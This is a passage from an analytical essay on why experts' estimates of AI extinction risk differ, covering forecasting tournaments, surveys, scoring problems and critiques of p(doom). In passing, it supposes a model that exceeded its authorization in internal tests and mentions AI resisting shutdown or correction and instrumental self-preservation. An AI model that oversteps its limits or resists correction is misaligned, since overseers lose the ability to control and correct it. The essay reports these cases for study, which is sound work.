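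When Rosenberg and colleagues extended the period to a thousand years and added other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute about this century therefore seems to be about how soon AI could cause a catastrophe and how severe it would be.

Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The two groups in that study used the same definition and the same date, but their medians were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's 20% for extinction or unrecoverable collapse is also higher than the 10% that the median expert in 2026 gave to AI killing a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid progress. Nearly any extinction or unrecoverable collapse would involve deaths on that scale, so the deaths of a tenth of humanity should be more probable. A person who held both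 views would come close to self-contradiction, so the concerned group and the 2026 experts do disagree.

### What some experts know and others don't

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, after emailing 1,090. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name.

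The opinions of respondents to Field's survey formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and turn off, and others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. Those who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the first view. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further and cites his survey as showing that people disagree about p(doom) partly because they differ in their exposure to safety arguments.

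The survey doesn't establish that, since Field reports no probability estimates. The correlations he found are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, which few people join unless they are already concerned. The concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side knew things the other didn't.

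Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about causes because he assigned people to readings at random. Three readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but he found no significant effect. This doesn't rule out a real effect, because only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text. The readings also took less than five minutes, so they can't replace years of familiarity with a subject.

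Even if lack of familiarity did explain some scepticism, it may not count as a difference in evidence. Instrumental convergence is largely an argument from premises that any machine-learning researcher could supply. Someone who hasn't heard it is rather like Amy, who knew enough to work out that her package had arrived but hadn't done so. If degrees of support don't depend on what people can work out, an expert who has never heard the argument may be wrong about what her own evidence supports. A relationalist would then have to count the difference as a real dispute, in which at least one person has made a mistake.

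Test results that only a company's staff have seen are a clearer case of different evidence. Suppose a company cancels the release of a new model because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorized to do. Staff who have seen the results then have relevant evidence that outside experts lack.

An employee and an outside researcher who began with the same prior would be in the position of Ben and Ann, and according to relationalism, both their estimates could be right. A news report about the tests would narrow the difference but not remove it. Readers might learn that the model had overstepped its limits, but not how often, how seriously, or under what conditions. They would also have to consider whether they would have heard about the tests if the results had been good.

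### Where do the arguments part?

The same news can also support opposite conclusions. When a company holds back a model that exceeded its authority, the model's behavior is some evidence that advanced AI will be hard to control, and the company's decision is some evidence that developers will act before a catastrophe. How much weight a person gives each depends on what they already think about AI systems and institutions.

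Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find where opposing arguments about AI first diverge. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. The paper's September 2026 revision covers 493 episodes, the latest from March of that year. Language models extracted what guests said about AI's risks and broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones it needed to make sense. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked and combined their answers.

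The models then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They classified the conclusions as conflicting in 7,526 of them and searched these pairs for conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a root if it would remain after the speakers settled the others. The table compares the kinds of premise at these roots with the kinds in the arguments as a whole.

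| Kind of premise | Share of root conflicts | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (why something happens) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will be true) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them. Most of their root disagreements were about how AI works and what it will do. Truong and colleagues describe the underlying question as whether AI is something its makers design, and can therefore control, or something whose abilities emerge in ways nobody can foresee.

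The finer distinctions are less reliable. In the first version of the study, the models traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to a single factual question, whether people can control advanced AI at all. In the revision, they traced it to three sources. One is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another is a causal claim that well-behaved AI systems could make the failures of others recoverable. The third is whether past success with countermeasures is a guide to risks that leave no second chance. The models class this last question as factual, but no one could settle it by looking it up.

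The share of evaluative roots also rose from 1% in the first version to 11% in the revision, while the share of definitional roots fell from 17% to about 4%. For the revision, Truong and colleagues had added material and allowed each pair more than one root. Causal and forecast premises together made up about two-thirds of the roots in both versions, so that result looks fairly robust, at least for podcast guests. Most of these guests were not giving numerical estimates, and they may not mention the considerations that matter most to them.

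A relationalist should treat most of these conflicts as real. If LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and Yampolskiy doesn't, they disagree about a proposition that will turn out true or false. One of them may have better evidence about it, in which case we have to ask whether they share the same evidence for this premise, too. The premise can't itself count as evidence, because it is a forecast, and a forecast is a judgment of how probable something is.

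Experts can give different estimates of the risk of catastrophe solely because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Suppose two experts accept the 2026 panel's medians of 2% for catastrophe after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, and assume no other scenario is possible. An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% probability should put the overall risk at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. One who gives it a 90% probability should put the risk at 9.2%. Their disagreement about the next few years would make their estimates differ by a factor of about three. The panel's forecasters also disagreed about later steps, with some expecting early warning events to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

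Moderate differences on several questions can add up to an enormous one. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main drivers of disagreement:

- how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- how hard it will be for an advanced AI to kill everyone;
- how well society will respond.

If an estimate is the product of four probabilities, one for each question, two people who differ by a factor of 3.6 on each will differ by a factor of about 168 overall. That is roughly the ratio between 20% and 0.12%.

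Rosenberg and colleagues found that these answers came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. Both generalizations may be true. The groups put AI in different reference classes, and it belongs to both, just as Ann and Ben's machine was both a prototype and a machine from its factory.

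### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists. The concerned group was made up of specialists, whom the researchers found through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, which takes existential risk seriously. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

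The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. That closed about a fifth of the gap in percentage points. In odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

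Evidence alone would need a likelihood ratio of 208 to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%. Ben's positive test had a ratio of four, so the sceptic would need nearly four independent results of that strength. It is hard to believe that the concerned group had such strong evidence in total and failed to mention it in eight weeks. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which counts against simple misunderstanding as the explanation for their disagreement.

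The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and that should change people's estimates for 2100. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether ARC Evals (now METR), an organisation that tests AI systems, would find that they could act autonomously, for example by resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The median pair of participants were 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would reduce that gap to about 21.5 points on average, a reduction of some 5%.

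A little arithmetic shows what this result means. In an invented case, a concerned expert will say 40% if the answer is yes and 15% if it is no, and a sceptic will say 3% or 0.5%. If both think there is a 20% chance of a yes, their present estimates must be 20% and 1%, which are 19 points apart. A yes would leave them 37 points apart and a no 14.5, and the average is

0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 14.5 = 19

so they should expect no convergence at all. This holds for any two people who give the crux the same probability, however much its answer would move them. Now suppose that the concerned expert gives a yes 40%. Her present estimate must then be 25%, 24 points above the sceptic's. Someone who puts the probability of a yes halfway between theirs, at 30%, would expect the answer to leave them about 21 points apart.

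A near-term question can therefore be expected to close a gap only if the two sides predict different answers to it. The low figure of 5% suggests that the groups expected fairly similar things by 2030, or that their differing expectations had little effect on their estimates for 2100. Individuals could still learn a good deal, since for at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question this informative, where one answer would lower a concerned person's estimate from 25% to 6.2% and the other would raise it to 29.7%.

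The remaining disagreement was largely about how to interpret the same material. The concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Two people can understand an argument perfectly and still reach very different estimates if one assigns it a likelihood ratio of 20 and the other assigns it 1.1.

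### Why didn't they converge?

Participants in the 2022 tournament had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing clues about a distant future, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

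The lack of movement alone would not support that explanation, because Bayesians who start from different priors, as Ben and Carla did, can share all their evidence and still disagree. Misjudging other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias, because a high prior for catastrophe is no reason to think that others share it. But someone whose colleagues are nearly all worried about AI could make that mistake innocently.

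The adversarial collaboration was also a hard test for persuasion. It had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. If the participants already knew the main arguments, discussion gave them little reason to change their views. So their failure to converge doesn't show that evidence about AI can't change minds, though it is evidence against the idea that the two groups differed mainly because one lacked facts that the other could easily have shared. Some evidence is harder to share, such as the impressions a researcher gains from years of working with AI systems, and it might explain part of the remaining gap.

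For a relationalist, most of that gap is probably a real dispute. Both sides could be right where their estimates differ because of evidence they don't share, but such evidence seems to explain only a small part of the gap in these studies. On Keynes's view, the shared evidence supports catastrophe to at most one degree, so 0.12% and 20% can't both match it. A permissivist can call both estimates rational, but must then accept that people with the same evidence can rationally give odds that differ by a factor of 208. Someone who believes in a common target would say that at least one group was far from it, but the lack of convergence doesn't show which.

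Other people's opinions may be part of the evidence too. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. They think this is probably because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, rather than because they want to fit in. If so, some of each side's confidence rests on trust in particular people. The sceptics and the concerned participants could tell each other whom they trusted, but that gave neither group much reason to trust the other's experts.

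## Can one estimate of an AI catastrophe be shown to be better than another?

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the result will favour the lower estimate by 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would become 50.7% confident in the lower one. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to observe it, so people can only ever see the outcome that provides almost no evidence about which estimate is better. The engineers who start Ann and Ben's machine, by contrast, will see the result whether or not it fails.

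### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score

This also distorts forecasters' incentives. Suppose the organisers promise to reward forecasters in 2101 according to their Brier scores. A forecaster whose credence in extinction is 3% would normally minimise her expected penalty by announcing 3%, because the Brier score is proper. But nobody can penalise her if humanity is extinct. If she announces x, her expected penalty is therefore 0.97 × x², which is smallest when x is zero, so she would do best to say that extinction is impossible. The effect is probably weak, since few people would change an answer for a prize 78 years away, but such a distant prize also gives them little reason to think hard.

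*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a pressure in the opposite direction. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure how large a risk is has a reason to report the higher end of her range. This distorts forecasts less than it might seem. Suppose she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a proper score rewards her for reporting the average, 1.7%. That is far above the middle figure, but it is also the credence she ought to have, just as someone with an unknown printing device should give "heads" 50%.

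According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the tournament's organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave her own estimate and predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded her for the accuracy of those predictions. They could calculate these scores as soon as everyone had answered.

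Reciprocal scoring relies on people having no better way to predict others' careful estimates than to make one of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real cases, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for extinction, where extra effort may bring nobody closer to the truth. Forecasters in a new tournament could also start from the published medians and adjust them slightly. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, they can all get perfect scores by predicting 5%, whether the evidence supports 0.005% or 50%.

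Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, that people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts. This would favour the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts were also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. The two groups were also small, with only 16 superforecasters and five experts.

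Another possible explanation for the superforecasters' high scores is that they already knew one another's opinions. They were better than the experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but no better at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

### How well did they forecast AI progress?

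The questions about nearer dates offer a more direct test. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

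| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four, so they were not independent.

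Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. One reason is that the climate experts, like the AI experts, expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but climate technology advanced slowly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may tend to expect too much progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts did better partly because AI happened to advance quickly.

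Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would also have been right to predict no extinction every year so far, but that is little evidence that they could predict one.

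Superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress outside this tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the website Metaculus were better calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still predicting too little progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress too.

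The group that did better on AI also gave higher estimates of extinction, but this does not show that the higher estimates are better. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared individuals, it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

### From benchmarks to extinction

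A good record of forecasting benchmarks would be a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction if both forecasts drew on the same skill. The tournament's 2030 questions will let researchers look for evidence of this by checking whether people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight. Even a strong result would require a large extrapolation to apply to extinction, from eight years to 78 and from measurable progress to an event without precedent.

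The record matters more directly for a superforecaster who gave a low estimate because she expected slow progress, since the benchmark results are a reason for her to raise it. Hadshar reports a survey after the tournament that gives some idea of how much. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The first row of the table shows the same people's estimates without that assumption.

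| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters', or six times if both groups assume that AGI arrives by 2070. So even if recent progress convinced everyone that AGI would arrive by then, most of the disagreement about this century would remain, because it concerns what would happen after AGI arrives. No benchmark tests that directly. Extending the period to 2200 reduces the ratio to a little over two, which suggests that superforecasters expect any catastrophe to take longer. The survey didn't define extinction as carefully as the tournament did, so small differences in this table mean little.

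### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of AI extinction well enough for governments to rely on it. An estimate based on past cases needs a reference class, and they think the usual ones, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are useless for predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it. An estimate based on theory needs a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable model for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which people usually trust because of the forecaster's record.

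Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

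These numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, 99% of their answers would be identical, and luck on those would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and that result would favour one in a million over 1% by about 20 to 1.

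So a record can expose exaggerated risks if it contains a few hundred of them, but nobody has a few hundred independent events that resemble extinction by AI. The case against comparing these estimates therefore rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection, about the reference class.

They also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If they had to rely on any of the tournament's estimates, they would choose the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that forecasting specialists did better than subject experts. Results from the questions that have since resolved don't support that choice, because the groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off about AI.

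Another objection is that people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe, whereas astronomers agree on what makes an asteroid hit the Earth and disagree only about quantities they can measure. One person thinks that capable AI systems will pursue their own goals unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Another thinks that companies and governments will correct faulty AI systems as they correct other faulty products. If both views predict the same events up to the catastrophe, those events can't be evidence for one over the other. On this argument, an unprecedented catastrophe has no canonical probability, meaning one that every reasonable scientific approach would converge on as evidence came in.

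Years without a catastrophe do little to show which estimate is better. Suppose one view implies a 30% risk of catastrophe over 75 years and the other a 1% risk, spread evenly in both cases. Ten years without a catastrophe favour the second view by only 1.05 to 1. If the first view is that the danger begins only when AI passes some level of ability, quiet years before then don't favour either view. Other news can widen the disagreement. When an AI system finds many security flaws, one side sees a dangerous ability and the other sees a way to repair software.

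People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe seldom predict exactly the same events before it. If they disagree about mechanisms, they usually also disagree about things observers can check, such as how often AI systems will resist correction in tests. The argument that their estimates can't be compared is strongest when they can't name any event before the catastrophe on which their predictions differ.

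Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much an estimate can depend on which possibilities a person lists. He discusses a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. AI might never become extremely powerful, people might ban it, it might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Grossi points out that people may need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI, so the last layer is less likely to hold if the third has failed. Raising the last layer's chance of failure to 75% brings the probability of doom to about 9.4%.

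The list may also leave out ways to survive. One unknown way with an even chance of failing would lower the original 6.25% to about 3.1%, and four would lower it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows what has been left out, Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or a range for doom, only a probability that depends on an assumption about the unknown possibilities.

This seems too strong in one respect. If the four original figures are right, adding more ways to survive can only lower the result, so it must lie between zero and 6.25%. Grossi's better reason is that the figures may be wrong, because the layers can interact. For example, an attempt to ban AI might fail and leave safety researchers further behind than if nobody had tried. The even chances are also arbitrary, and they face the same difficulty as treating all lengths or all volumes as equally likely in the cube factory.

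### Would another kind of number be better?

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability hides how little people know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star, in his technical sense, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones, you will give a star a probability of 1/3.

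Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: how strongly the evidence points to catastrophe, how strongly it points the other way, and how much they don't know. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The result is 25% for an expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0. It is also 25% for an expert who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, even though she reports knowing almost nothing.

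The worried and sceptical groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied began with median estimates of 25% and 0.1%. Lohn shows that they could still have agreed about the evidence for catastrophe. Both groups could have given that evidence 0.0005, with the sceptics giving 0.4995 to the evidence against and the worried group giving it 0.0015. Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility. Finding out would be useful, because if they did agree, both sides could stop repeating the case for catastrophe and discuss the case against it.

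But these numbers are harder to score than probabilities. An expert who gives catastrophe a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 has made a claim compatible with almost any outcome. The rules for combining experts' estimates also give very different results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2%. Lohn admits that the methods can produce paradoxes and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. He says that accuracy isn't the main reason to adopt them. The methods help people explain their uncertainty, but they can't show whose estimate is better.

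### Choosing without a reliable number

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price answers the sceptics by arguing that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' judgments, because some choices can't wait and doing nothing is a choice too. The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers later told investigators that they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. That one failure favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. But Feynman presumably asked them after the explosion, so they already knew what had happened.

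Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that rate. The risk per flight and the risk per century aren't really comparable, but by any similar standard both 0.38% and 3% are high enough that governments should take the risk seriously without first having to decide which estimate is better.

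Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this relies on numbers nobody has justified. They think a state needs good reasons before it restricts people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who uses a high estimate to argue for limits on AI development. Price puts the burden on those who would disregard the risk, because their mistake would be much worse. More accurate forecasts would not settle that disagreement. Both positions allow measures that have few drawbacks and help whether the risk is large or small, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This claim is also a judgment about the probability of an unprecedented event under different policies, so it needs the same justification they ask of others.

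In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander defends giving numerical probabilities for events that happen only once. He argues that if an expert says only that something is "unlikely", listeners can't tell whether she means 5% or 25%, and they may need to act differently in the two cases. A probability also doesn't have to express how much someone knows. 50% may be the right estimate for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction and a process you know nothing about, and anyone who wants to know the basis for the estimate can ask.

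Alexander also describes what makes some numbers better than others. When Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team, gives events a 17% chance, they happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters independently reach similar numbers, and an oil trader who relied on these numbers would make better decisions than one who guessed. If someone objects that the 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander would call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

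Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* replies that a forecaster's good calibration on elections is no evidence that her estimate of extinction is accurate. It also asks what outcome could show that a 30% estimate for AI catastrophe was wrong. No single outcome could, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The objection about calibration is harder to answer. Estimates of extinction from AI lack most of what makes Samotsvety's 17% useful, since good forecasters don't converge on them and nobody can check whether they lead to better decisions. Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in such estimates than in forecasts about politics. His argument shows that an expert does nothing wrong by saying 20%, but it gives no reason to prefer her estimate to a colleague's 2%.

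### What people can still check

Some estimates can be criticized without waiting for any event, because they conflict with other estimates by the same person. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI exists by 2070. A superforecaster who holds both views can't consistently give AGI by 2070 a probability above 22.5%, since 22.5% × 1% is already 0.225%. If recent progress has persuaded her that AGI by 2070 is 70% likely, she would have to raise her overall estimate of extinction to at least 0.7% or lower her 1% estimate. Relationalists and defenders of a common target can agree on this criticism, because it depends only on whether her estimates are consistent with each other.

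The probabilities of extinction from separate causes should also add up to roughly the total. For 2100, Hadshar lists superforecasters' medians of 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for engineered and natural diseases, and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These add up to 0.47%, but the median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians from a group don't have to add up, so the gap doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. A single forecaster who gave all these figures would have to explain the remaining 0.53% or change at least one figure.

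Forecasts of intermediate events offer another check if the two sides' forecasts differ. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, and a no would favour the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1. These ratios are close to the ones for extinction, but here people will be alive to score the forecasts whichever way the question resolves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of which kinds of forecaster do best.

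Such results bear on the probability of catastrophe only if forecasters state beforehand how each answer would change their estimates, as participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues did with their cruxes. If someone then keeps her old estimate whatever the answer is, others can point out that she is ignoring her own forecast. If both sides also agree in advance that an event would make catastrophe more likely, it can't lead one side to raise its estimate and the other to lower it.

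Very low estimates face a further test, which applies even if every step in the reasoning looks sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the probability of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

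P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

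It is generous to assume that only one in a thousand arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. To judge a particular argument, Ord and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities that its background theory is adequate, that its model applies the theory adequately, and that its calculations are correct.

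Suppose a sceptic has an argument that AI extinction has a probability of one in a million. She is 95% confident in the theory, 80% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculations. The argument then has about a 75% chance of being sound. If she would put the probability of extinction at 1% without the argument, her overall estimate should be about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the argument's figure. To keep her estimate below two in a million, she would have to think the chance of a flaw was less than about one in 10,000. Hardly anyone can claim that much confidence in an argument about future technology.

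Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, a hidden flaw is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other figure is higher. Doubt about an argument for an estimate close to 100% should lower the estimate. If someone has an argument that makes catastrophe 99.9% certain, but thinks it has a 10% chance of being flawed and would estimate 10% if it were, her overall estimate should be about 91%. She can reduce such doubts by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first, because the chance that both are flawed is lower than the chance that a particular one is.

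The correction is small for estimates in between. Suppose an expert's argument gives 3%, but she thinks it has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case she would say 1%. She should lower her estimate only to 2.8%. A superforecaster with the same doubts, whose argument gives 0.38%, should raise hers to about 0.44%. After both have allowed for their own mistakes, their estimates still differ by a factor of more than six.
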